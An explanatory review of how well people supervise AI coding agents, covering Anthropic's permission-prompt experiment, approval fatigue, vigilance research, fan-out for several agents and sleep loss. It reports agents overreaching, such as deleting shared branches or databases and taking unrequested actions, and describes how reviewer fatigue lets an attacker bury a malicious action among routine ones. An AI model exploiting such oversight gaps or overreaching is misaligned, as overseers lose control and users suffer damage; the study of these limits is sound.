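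Other features of the experiment could make the measured catch rate too high. People usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, although these testers may have thought they were being judged on their code. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes are often subtle. In an earlier engineering post, Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a project. The agent tried to delete the copies on a shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A reviewer would expect to see a command that deletes branches, so she could miss the mistake.

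Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the experiment in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. It didn't publish the list of commands or say how often testers refused safe ones. A tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same score as one who sometimes recognised danger. Real users refuse about 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that the testers did recognise some of the dangerous commands. But the 5% they refused late in a session is barely above that 3%.

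Some people may review commands well even if the average is low. Anthropic's engineering post acknowledges that for a person who checks every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Nobody measured the testers' sleep or alcohol use, so 13.6% is best read as a baseline for ordinary inattention. That rate is already so low that impairment could not make it much worse. If people late in a session refuse only 5% of dangerous commands, being drunk can lower that rate by at most five percentage points. An experiment on drunk people clicking through routine prompts might therefore find no effect, but that would not show they were fit to supervise. The effect of alcohol would be easier to detect in a task that sober people do well.

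### What people do with real prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article, or 93%, according to the earlier engineering post. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual actions. People can evidently say no to an agent, but a plan is easier to judge because it comes before the work starts and is written in ordinary language. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. More informative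 displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, accompany other kinds of approval. Some of the gap between 39% and 3% may therefore exist because a raw command gives users little information to judge.

Many people turn off some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. Even a 13.6% catch rate would be an improvement on these sessions, because no prompt gives people the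 chance to refuse an action.

Anthropic also compared the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

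This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because it leaves out the sessions that were never flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. The published percentages would then mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode, so manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't give the real numbers. Users also chose their own mode, and people working on live systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there can do serious damage.

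### Why easier tests give higher scores

In a browser game that asks players to approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The developer's write-up, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, covers about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays.

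About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. A player who caught two-thirds of threats and wrongly blocked a fifth of safe commands would make about 23 correct refusals and 13 mistaken ones per 100 commands. If only one in 1,000 real commands were dangerous, the same player would make about 200 mistaken refusals and at most one correct one per 1,000 commands. With so many false alarms, she would soon start refusing less and miss more threats. People also tend to overlook rare things, which would make her miss even more.

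Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, though in the game it only deleted old build files. But the time limit probably lowered scores, and the players were volunteers who had come across a game, so they may not be typical of people who use agents at work.

A more controlled experiment also found a fairly high catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group of 34 participants had to approve or refuse every action. They refused 59.6%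 of the overreaching actions and approved 94.1% of those the task required.

Participants' decisions varied a lot between actions. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many of those 30 presumably thought the call was a good idea. Excluding the call raises the catch rate to about 68%. Yan's participants were judging whether an action suited them as well as whether it was safe, so not all of their "misses" are mistakes.

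| | Who reviewed | How common the bad actions were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers doing coding work | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a timed game | About 34% | About 66% |

The people who scored well had no task except reviewing actions. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of each action and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done, so their situation is the closest of the three to everyday agent use.

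### Why people stop reading

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the experiment would suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

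The interviewees gave several reasons. One found the requests so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read anything. Some relaxed because the agent was working in a sandbox, an isolated area where it could do little damage.

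It is sensible to check an agent's actions less carefully when it runs in a sandbox, provided that the sandbox works. Approving prompts unread to meet a deadline is riskier, because the deadline also leaves less time to repair any damage. A log of approvals doesn't show which of these reasons a person had.

Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents.

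Developers who reviewed code carefully were not necessarily as careful with permissions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without checking it closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. This leaves a gap in supervision, because a command can delete a database without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to look less closely when the agent did ask for approval.

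Researchers often mention approval fatigue, but it is hard to tell from these surveys how much ordinary tiredness contributes. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but the question did not separate these reasons. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it properly. One associated these lapses with being tired and slouching, and another watched YouTube while the agent worked.

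The 12 interviewees also disagreed about whether they notice when they stop paying attention. One said it was a problem of discipline, since they knew perfectly well what they were doing. Another said they might not realise it when they were really busy. People who don't notice the lapse can't decide to start checking again until something alerts them. An obvious error sometimes did this. One interviewee became alert again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

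### Looking without understanding

So far, missed dangers have mostly looked like a failure to read. But some people read carefully and still approve the wrong thing.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used an agent to write six short programs. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic checks didn't reveal. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, for instance, but ignored them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. In the 71 cases with a usable result, the participants' reviews ended as follows:

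| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did no checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. They had made some extra effort to check in 37 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, so telling them to pay attention would have helped in only a few. Most needed to know *what* to check. A participant could find the refund mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the bill came to zero, but asking the agent to "check the code" might not reveal it.

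The participants could rarely tell when they had missed a defect. In 79% of the failed cases with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes for those they missed, although finding and fixing a defect also takes time.

Participants who were better at Python fixed more defects, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. A visible error seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a program that had plainly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is only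 weak evidence.

These participants reviewed finished code and could take as long as they liked. A permission prompt gives people less information, because the text of a command often doesn't reveal its effects. In the browser game, players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. That command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", which in the game sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed the script's contents, so probably some players didn't look there and others looked but didn't see the problem.

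The same thing happens outside games. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of damage, and poor review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, people had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt hadn't given them enough information. For example, one agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but could do anything, depending on what is in the file.

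People who supervise agents on websites also miss things because they look only where the agent is working. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports an experiment with 22 people and 16 websites, each containing one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Participants did half the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched a recording of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator and could pause it or reject its actions.

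People avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. They often rejected a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which protected them even if they hadn't spotted the trick. When the agent asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, they almost always examined the request. Such requests were rare, which may be why people took them seriously. The results were also partly due to the choice of agent, because the researchers had picked the one that performed best in their earlier tests.

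But participants noticed fewer of the tricks when supervising. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, against 59% when working alone, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. When the page hid information, they avoided the trick only a third of the time. The individual percentages are rough, with about 11 people per website in each condition, but they fit the results of *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, which found that users step in when, for example, the agent clicks the wrong thing or gets stuck in a loop. Users don't get that kind of cue when a mistake looks like progress.

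A person who has stopped reading approval prompts needs fewer of them, or a break. Neither does much for a person who reads the command but can't tell what it will do. That person needs better information, such as a report of what happened when the command ran in a sandbox. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built this method for automated reviewers.

Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts may not be enough for people to catch overreaching actions, even when the descriptions are clear. In a second group of 44 people, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for participants to review, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions.

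## What happens to attention during long supervision, or when one person watches several agents?

With permission prompts, the overseer at least knows when to look. An agent in auto mode seldom asks for permission, so its overseer has to watch mostly correct work for a mistake that may never happen. Psychologists have studied the ability to do this, called vigilance, since the Second World War, mostly with laboratory tasks and sober, rested volunteers.

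In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why trained British radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job, in which a clock hand moved in regular steps across a blank background. Now and then it took a double step, which volunteers had to report. They missed more and more of these over a two-hour watch. This tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer one watches is called the vigilance decrement.

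Attention starts to decline within the first half hour. Mackworth's volunteers became about 10% less accurate in that time and declined more gradually afterwards, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies. In many later experiments, accuracy stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes. But people still notice many targets after the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories, in which detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from roughly 70% to a little over 50% in the other two. These are group averages, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) notes that individuals seldom follow such a smooth curve. An overseer therefore can't assume that she will be fine for 20 minutes and useless after 35.

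Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could each reduce or remove the decrement. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a notice asking users to review an agent's work carefully may not help either.

### Failing to notice, or deciding not to say anything

A person may report fewer signals because she has become worse at recognising them, or because she now wants more evidence before she reports anything. Researchers separate the two by also counting false alarms. They calculate sensitivity, written d′, as

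d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose an overseer starts the evening by flagging 80% of an agent's mistakes and 5% of its correct steps. An hour later she flags 65% of the mistakes and 2% of the correct steps. Her d′ has barely changed, from 2.5 to 2.4. She can still tell good steps from bad ones about as well as before, but she has become more reluctant to object.

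Psychologists have argued about the cause of the decrement since 1963, when one team found that people grew more reluctant to report a signal and another found a real loss of sensitivity. In the more recent analyses that Hemmerich and colleagues review, reluctance and momentary lapses of attention predict the decrement more consistently than lost sensitivity does. Lapses are hard to tell apart from reluctance because someone who has stopped looking at the screen also produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

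A reluctant overseer may see an odd command from an agent and assume it is fine, so an easy way to pause the agent and ask would help her. An overseer who is thinking about dinner needs a sound to bring her attention back.

### Would a break help?

Several theories try to explain the decrement, and they imply different things about breaks:

| Explanation | Why people miss more signals | What a break should do |
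|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Watching uses up a limited supply of attention | Restore detection, and a longer rest should restore more |
| Boredom and mind-wandering | The task is too dull to hold attention, which drifts to other thoughts | Help by breaking the monotony, even if the person doesn't rest |
| Weakening control | The supply stays constant, but people get worse at keeping it on the task | Help if it brings their attention back to the task |
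| Rational withdrawal of effort | People weigh the task, often unconsciously, against better uses of their attention | Help if they get something else done; pay or interest should help without a break |

*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* directly contrasts the first two theories, since depleted attention needs rest while bored people should respond to rewards. The other predictions about breaks are inferences from the theories.

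Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain with the depletion theory, because answering the phone is hardly a rest. A 1958 experiment by Jenkins, described by Klein and Feltmate, poses a similar problem. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and slow reactions, yet half a minute seems too short to restore a depleted resource. Other evidence fits the theory better. In another 1958 experiment, a longer interruption speeded up reactions more than a shorter one. Sleep deprivation also makes the decrement worse, as one would expect if people started with less in reserve.

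The evidence on motivation is also mixed. In one experiment, rewards improved performance only briefly. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe newer experiments in which motivated and interested people's performance declined less and their minds wandered less. They conclude that no single theory explains all the results. For an overseer, though, a short interruption takes little time and could help under any of the four theories.

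### Does attention fade in real jobs?

Peter Hancock argues that experimenters create the decrement by making people watch something they would never choose to watch. Studies of real work could test this, but Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the decrement in a medical database and knew of only four from real workplaces.

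Four studies of sustained attention had mixed results. Wartime radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes. Sixteen radar operators in a later study, who watched live air traffic with simulated data mixed in, did not. Airport screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, found as many planted threats as colleagues limited to 20 minutes. Norwegian radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers over their first 100 cases, but their false alarms fell by 19%.

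Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts' cancer detection didn't change over 200 consecutive women, which took most of them more than two hours. They got faster, from about 74 seconds per woman to 55. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, but false alarms went back up after a break.

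This is strong evidence against a universal half-hour limit. In part of the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so an easier run of cases at the end can't explain it. The researchers think the experts became stricter about what counted as suspicious, like the overseer in the d′ example. They recalled women so readily at the start that becoming stricter made them miss hardly any more cancers.

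Breast screening differs from radar in ways that probably matter. The experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks, and a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, whereas a radar blip disappears. An overseer who reads an agent's finished changes is more like the mammogram reader, while one who follows its live output is more like the radar operator. Long sessions may therefore impair live watching more than self-paced review.

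However, self-pacing is evidently not enough to keep people attentive. Permission prompts also stay open until someone answers them, yet the catch rate of Anthropic's testers still appeared to fall after 50 prompts. The testers did have much less at stake than a doctor looking for cancer.

### When mistakes become rare

Even a fresh overseer is likely to miss a larger share of an agent's mistakes when the agent rarely makes them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this rare-target effect in people searching artificial baggage scans. People missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of scans contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in other laboratory searches, untrained people have missed 40% or more of targets that appeared in 10% of images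 or fewer.

One reason people miss rare targets is that they stop looking sooner. Someone who has searched 200 bags and found nothing learns that "nothing there" is nearly always right, so she inspects less of the next bag. Another reason is mind-wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues compared 60 people's searches when targets appeared in 10% and 50% of trials, and concluded that drifting attention was the main reason for missing the rare ones (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

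The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

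This has an odd consequence for AI agents. A more reliable agent makes fewer dangerous mistakes, so its overseer will probably catch a smaller share of them. The number of dangerous actions that get past the overseer is

harm = number of actions × share that are dangerous × (1 − catch rate)

The following figures are invented, with a drop in the catch rate that is plausible given the search experiments:

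| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous actions | 100 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| Dangerous actions refused | 70 | 4 |
| Dangerous actions carried out | 30 | 6 |

The newer agent's overseer catches a much smaller share of the dangerous actions, but only a fifth as many get through. Any agent that proposed fewer than 30 dangerous actions would do less harm than the older one even if its overseer approved everything. If the overseer is a poor reviewer to begin with, a smaller reduction in dangerous actions is enough to make up for losing the review. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 86 of the older agent's 100 dangerous actions would get through, so a 14% reduction would be enough.

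But people may give a more reliable agent more to do. If the newer agent took ten times as many actions, 60 dangerous ones would get through, twice as many as with the older agent. The calculation also treats all dangerous actions as equally bad, but the newer agent's remaining mistakes could be worse than the older agent's, especially if users have given it access to more important systems.

### The ironies of automation

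Chemical plants and aircraft cockpits had this problem long before AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that couldn't be automated. The operator watches a machine that rarely fails and has to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

She argued that watching is poor preparation for taking over. Skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has monitored a plant for years may have become a beginner again. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. In plants run by hand, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

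Bainbridge also thought that nobody could watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour, but the breast-screening results suggest this is too sweeping. Her other objection to monitoring, which has held up better, is that if a computer is there because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't reliably check whether each decision is right. The operator can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

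Automation can also hide a developing fault. A control system that corrects for a leak will keep the readings normal until it can no longer compensate. Similarly, when a coding agent works around one error after another, the user sees steady progress and learns of the underlying problem late. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and that a plant shut down automatically if this was simple and cheap. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because operators get so little practice.

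The out-of-the-loop problem is the slow, poorly informed response of somebody who has only been watching. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions, and then had the program fail. People took longer to decide after the failure in the conditions where their situation awareness had been low. How much control they had kept while using the program made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people who no longer made the decisions themselves took in information passively.

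*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a later laboratory experiment with 30 participants, found that people recovered worse from automation failures when the machine had been carrying out the actions for them. A coding agent also carries out the actions, so a user who chose the plan may still be badly placed to fix it if it fails, because she has not run any of the commands.

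These experiments were small and used machines much simpler than AI agents, but the problem appeared even in people who weren't drunk or exhausted. An impaired overseer starts with the same out-of-date understanding as anyone else and is probably slower to correct it.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Running several agents at once gives the overseer more to do, which might keep her from getting bored. Experiments on watching several displays have had conflicting results. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

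Robot researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, developed the measure, called fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give it in this form:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

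Neglect time is how long a robot can be left alone, on average, before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one works alone. Adding one, for the first robot, gives the total number the person can supervise.

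Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 12 minutes and each check takes a rested person 3 minutes. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is then 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. If fatigue lengthens each check to 4 minutes, fan-out falls to 4, and if checks take 6 minutes, it falls to 3. A person who launches five agents in the morning may therefore be able to supervise only three by evening, even though the agents haven't changed.

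Even the rested person's figure is too high, because it would have her checking agents every minute of the day. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites earlier findings that performance drops significantly when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, each agent takes 3 minutes of every 15, or 20% of the rested person's time, so she should run three. If each check takes 4 minutes, each agent takes 25% of her time, and she should run two.

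Cummings and Mitchell also added the time a machine spends waiting for help:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. If the tired overseer in the example takes 4 minutes per check and notices each problem 2 minutes late, her fan-out is 12 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1 = 3, compared with 4 if she noticed immediately. In a simulation where each person supervised four military drones, accounting for waiting time lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could handle by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused the most delay. The estimate still fell by 36% in a highly automated version that needed the operator only for exceptions, the version most like an agent in auto mode.

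Crandall and colleagues' formula assumes identical, independent machines. For a mixed group, they check whether each machine can be left alone long enough for the person to attend to all the others. One agent that needs frequent checks can make the whole group unmanageable. If three agents each need 3-minute checks and one of them can be left for only 5 minutes, checking the other two takes 6 minutes, so the overseer will always get back to it late.

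Fan-out is a useful guide for work that gets gradually worse without attention, such as when an agent drifts away from what the user wanted, but a poor guide to sudden, irreversible mistakes. An agent that can usually work alone for 12 minutes can still delete a database in nine seconds while the overseer is looking at another agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of such systems.

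### What workers say about supervising AI

In March 2026, Boston Consulting Group published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers that linked supervising AI to mental fatigue. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) named the condition. Workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little. Perceived productivity was highest among people using three AI tools at once and lower among those using more than four, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*.

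All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody checked the participants' work. People with "brain fry" reported making 39% more major errors, but people who feel exhausted may just remember more of their mistakes.

The survey also can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. Companies may give the most AI tools to people who already have too much to do, and overwork would then explain both the oversight and the fatigue. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that workers were asked whether they had ever had mental fatigue resulting from excessive use or oversight of AI, so they had to judge the cause themselves. Of those who used AI, 14% said yes, which could include people who had felt it only once.

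It is unclear how much of the survey concerns agents. Fortune (2026) gives reading and interpreting AI-written text as an example of high oversight, and contrasts it with an agent doing administrative tasks. The Decoder, however, describes supervising agents as the strongest source of strain. The survey is a good reason to measure fatigue among people who supervise agents, but it doesn't establish how many agents one person can safely supervise or how much performance suffers.

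### When asking more often makes oversight worse

If reviewing tires people, then sending them every action for approval could let more dangerous ones through. The June 2026 model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* works out when this would happen. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run without review, and the rest go to a person. The chance that the person judges a request correctly depends on how many she has already handled:

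r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is her capacity, the number she can review before fatigue sets in. If C is 25, she is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests. Her reliability falls to 90% at request 30 and 60% at request 45, then stays at 20% from request 65 onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. The guard may score one too low and let it run, or the guard may send it to a reviewer who is too tired to catch it. The chance of the second is 1 − r(ℓ). Raising the threshold causes more misses of the first kind, while lowering it causes more of the second. The simulation tried different thresholds on 125 coding-agent actions:

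| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when she reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in all three cases, because harmless requests wore the model's reviewer out before a dangerous one arrived. This result depends on the guard being able to tell, at least roughly, which actions are harmless. If every action were equally likely to be dangerous, reviewing more of them could only help, because even when exhausted, the reviewer in the model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions sent to her.

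Suppose a supervisor's capacity is 25 actions and the only dangerous action is the last of 100. If she reviews all 100, she has a 20% chance of catching it. If the guard lets the 75 lowest-scoring actions run without review, she will certainly catch the dangerous one if it is among the 25 she sees. The guard could therefore wrongly let it run up to 80% of the time, and she would still catch it at least as often as if she reviewed all 100.

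An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying a malicious action among routine ones. In the simulation, when the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that referred 26% resisted the attack until the attacker had added about 100. With around 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard.

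No human reviewer took part in the simulation, and the slope of 0.02, the 20% floor and the capacities are all assumptions. One person labelled all 125 actions and chose hard cases, so 83 counted as needing approval or blocking. In real use, harmless actions are far more common. The guard could then safely remove more requests, but dangerous ones would also be rarer and easier to miss, which the model does not include.

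The model also overestimates how reliable a fresh reviewer is. It starts her at 100% reliability, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Its assumption that she never recovers, however long she rests, is too pessimistic. If the English mammogram readers had followed this curve with a capacity of 50, they would have been missing most cancers well before their hundredth case.

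Yan's experiment is the closest human test of the idea. Automatically approving the harmless actions didn't help participants refuse the overreaching ones, but they had at most 18 actions to review, which may have been too few to tire anyone. A fair test would need sessions long enough to tire the people who review every action.

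## What do sleep loss and alcohol do to the judgement an overseer needs?

No published experiment has tested drunk or sleep-deprived overseers of AI agents, so any answer is an inference from similar tasks, such as programming after a night awake, checking a computer's suggestions at dawn, or managing a simulated emergency after several drinks. These tasks resemble supervising an agent more than driving does, but participants often did the work themselves instead of watching a machine do it.

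### Attention after a night awake

Sleep researchers usually measure alertness with the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), in which a volunteer watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a signal appears. The signals come at unpredictable intervals. Sleep-deprived people respond more slowly on average and sometimes fail to respond at all, partly because of microsleeps, which are brief lapses into a sleep-like state. An overseer in this condition could follow an agent's live output quite well for several minutes and then miss the few seconds in which they needed to intervene.

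One short night does much less harm. *Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of more than 31,000 users of Microsoft products that compared their sleep with how fast they typed and clicked in Bing. Reaction times were up to 4% longer after less than six hours' sleep than after seven to nine. Recovery from two short nights in a row could take six days. A 4% delay would rarely matter to an overseer, although typing speed is a poor guide to judgement.

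### Programming without sleep

Fucci and colleagues' own experiment tested a skill closer to supervising a coding agent. They gave 45 final-year computer science students in Italy 90 minutes, starting at 9 a.m., to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin. Of the 45, 23 had agreed to stay awake the night before and 22 had slept normally. The researchers then ran 13 hidden checks on each program.

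The researchers excluded eight of the sleep-deprived students because their reaction-time tests suggested that they might have slept. The other 15 passed an average of 14% of the checks, or about two out of 13, compared with 29%, or about four, for the rested students. Including the eight made almost no difference to the result.

The students chose their own group, because law and university rules prevented the researchers from making anyone lose sleep. People who volunteer to stay up all night may differ from those who don't, although the two groups had similar grades and earlier coursework results. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, since the results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a huge one.

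Six sleep-deprived students and one rested student completed no recognisable programming step. A sleep-deprived student later said they had doubted pieces of code they would normally have understood.

The researchers also asked everyone to write a test before each piece of code. This requires deciding in advance what a correct result would look like, which most people needed to do when they missed the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The sleep-deprived students followed this practice in 25% of their activity and the rested students in 45%, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing three outcomes.

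An overseer mostly reads an agent's code, and someone too tired to program well may still recognise bad code. The experiment is therefore better evidence about taking over from an agent than about reviewing its work.

### Checking a machine's suggestions at night

Tired people can be more careful than rested ones. In one experiment, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an alarm went off and an automatic assistant offered a diagnosis, which the students could check against the system's readings or simply accept. Each student did one session during the day and one from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The assistant was right every time until near the end of the student's second session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who encountered this mistake during the day accepted it, compared with one of the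 16 who encountered it at night.

The students also looked at more of the relevant readings at night (97% against 92%) and spent about three seconds longer on each check. They seem to have noticed their own tiredness and compensated for it, but this took more effort, and they responded more slowly to a side task. Those whose assistant normally carried out the repairs struggled more at night when they had to go back to working by hand. In another experiment, sleep loss made people less accurate at docking a simulated spacecraft by hand.

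The result is based on one wrong diagnosis per student, so the true difference could be much smaller. Conditions were also unusually favourable to careful checking, because the researchers had told the students that the assistant was imperfect and an alarm signalled when to look. Someone answering her sixtieth permission prompt at 4 a.m. may have no such reason to check carefully.

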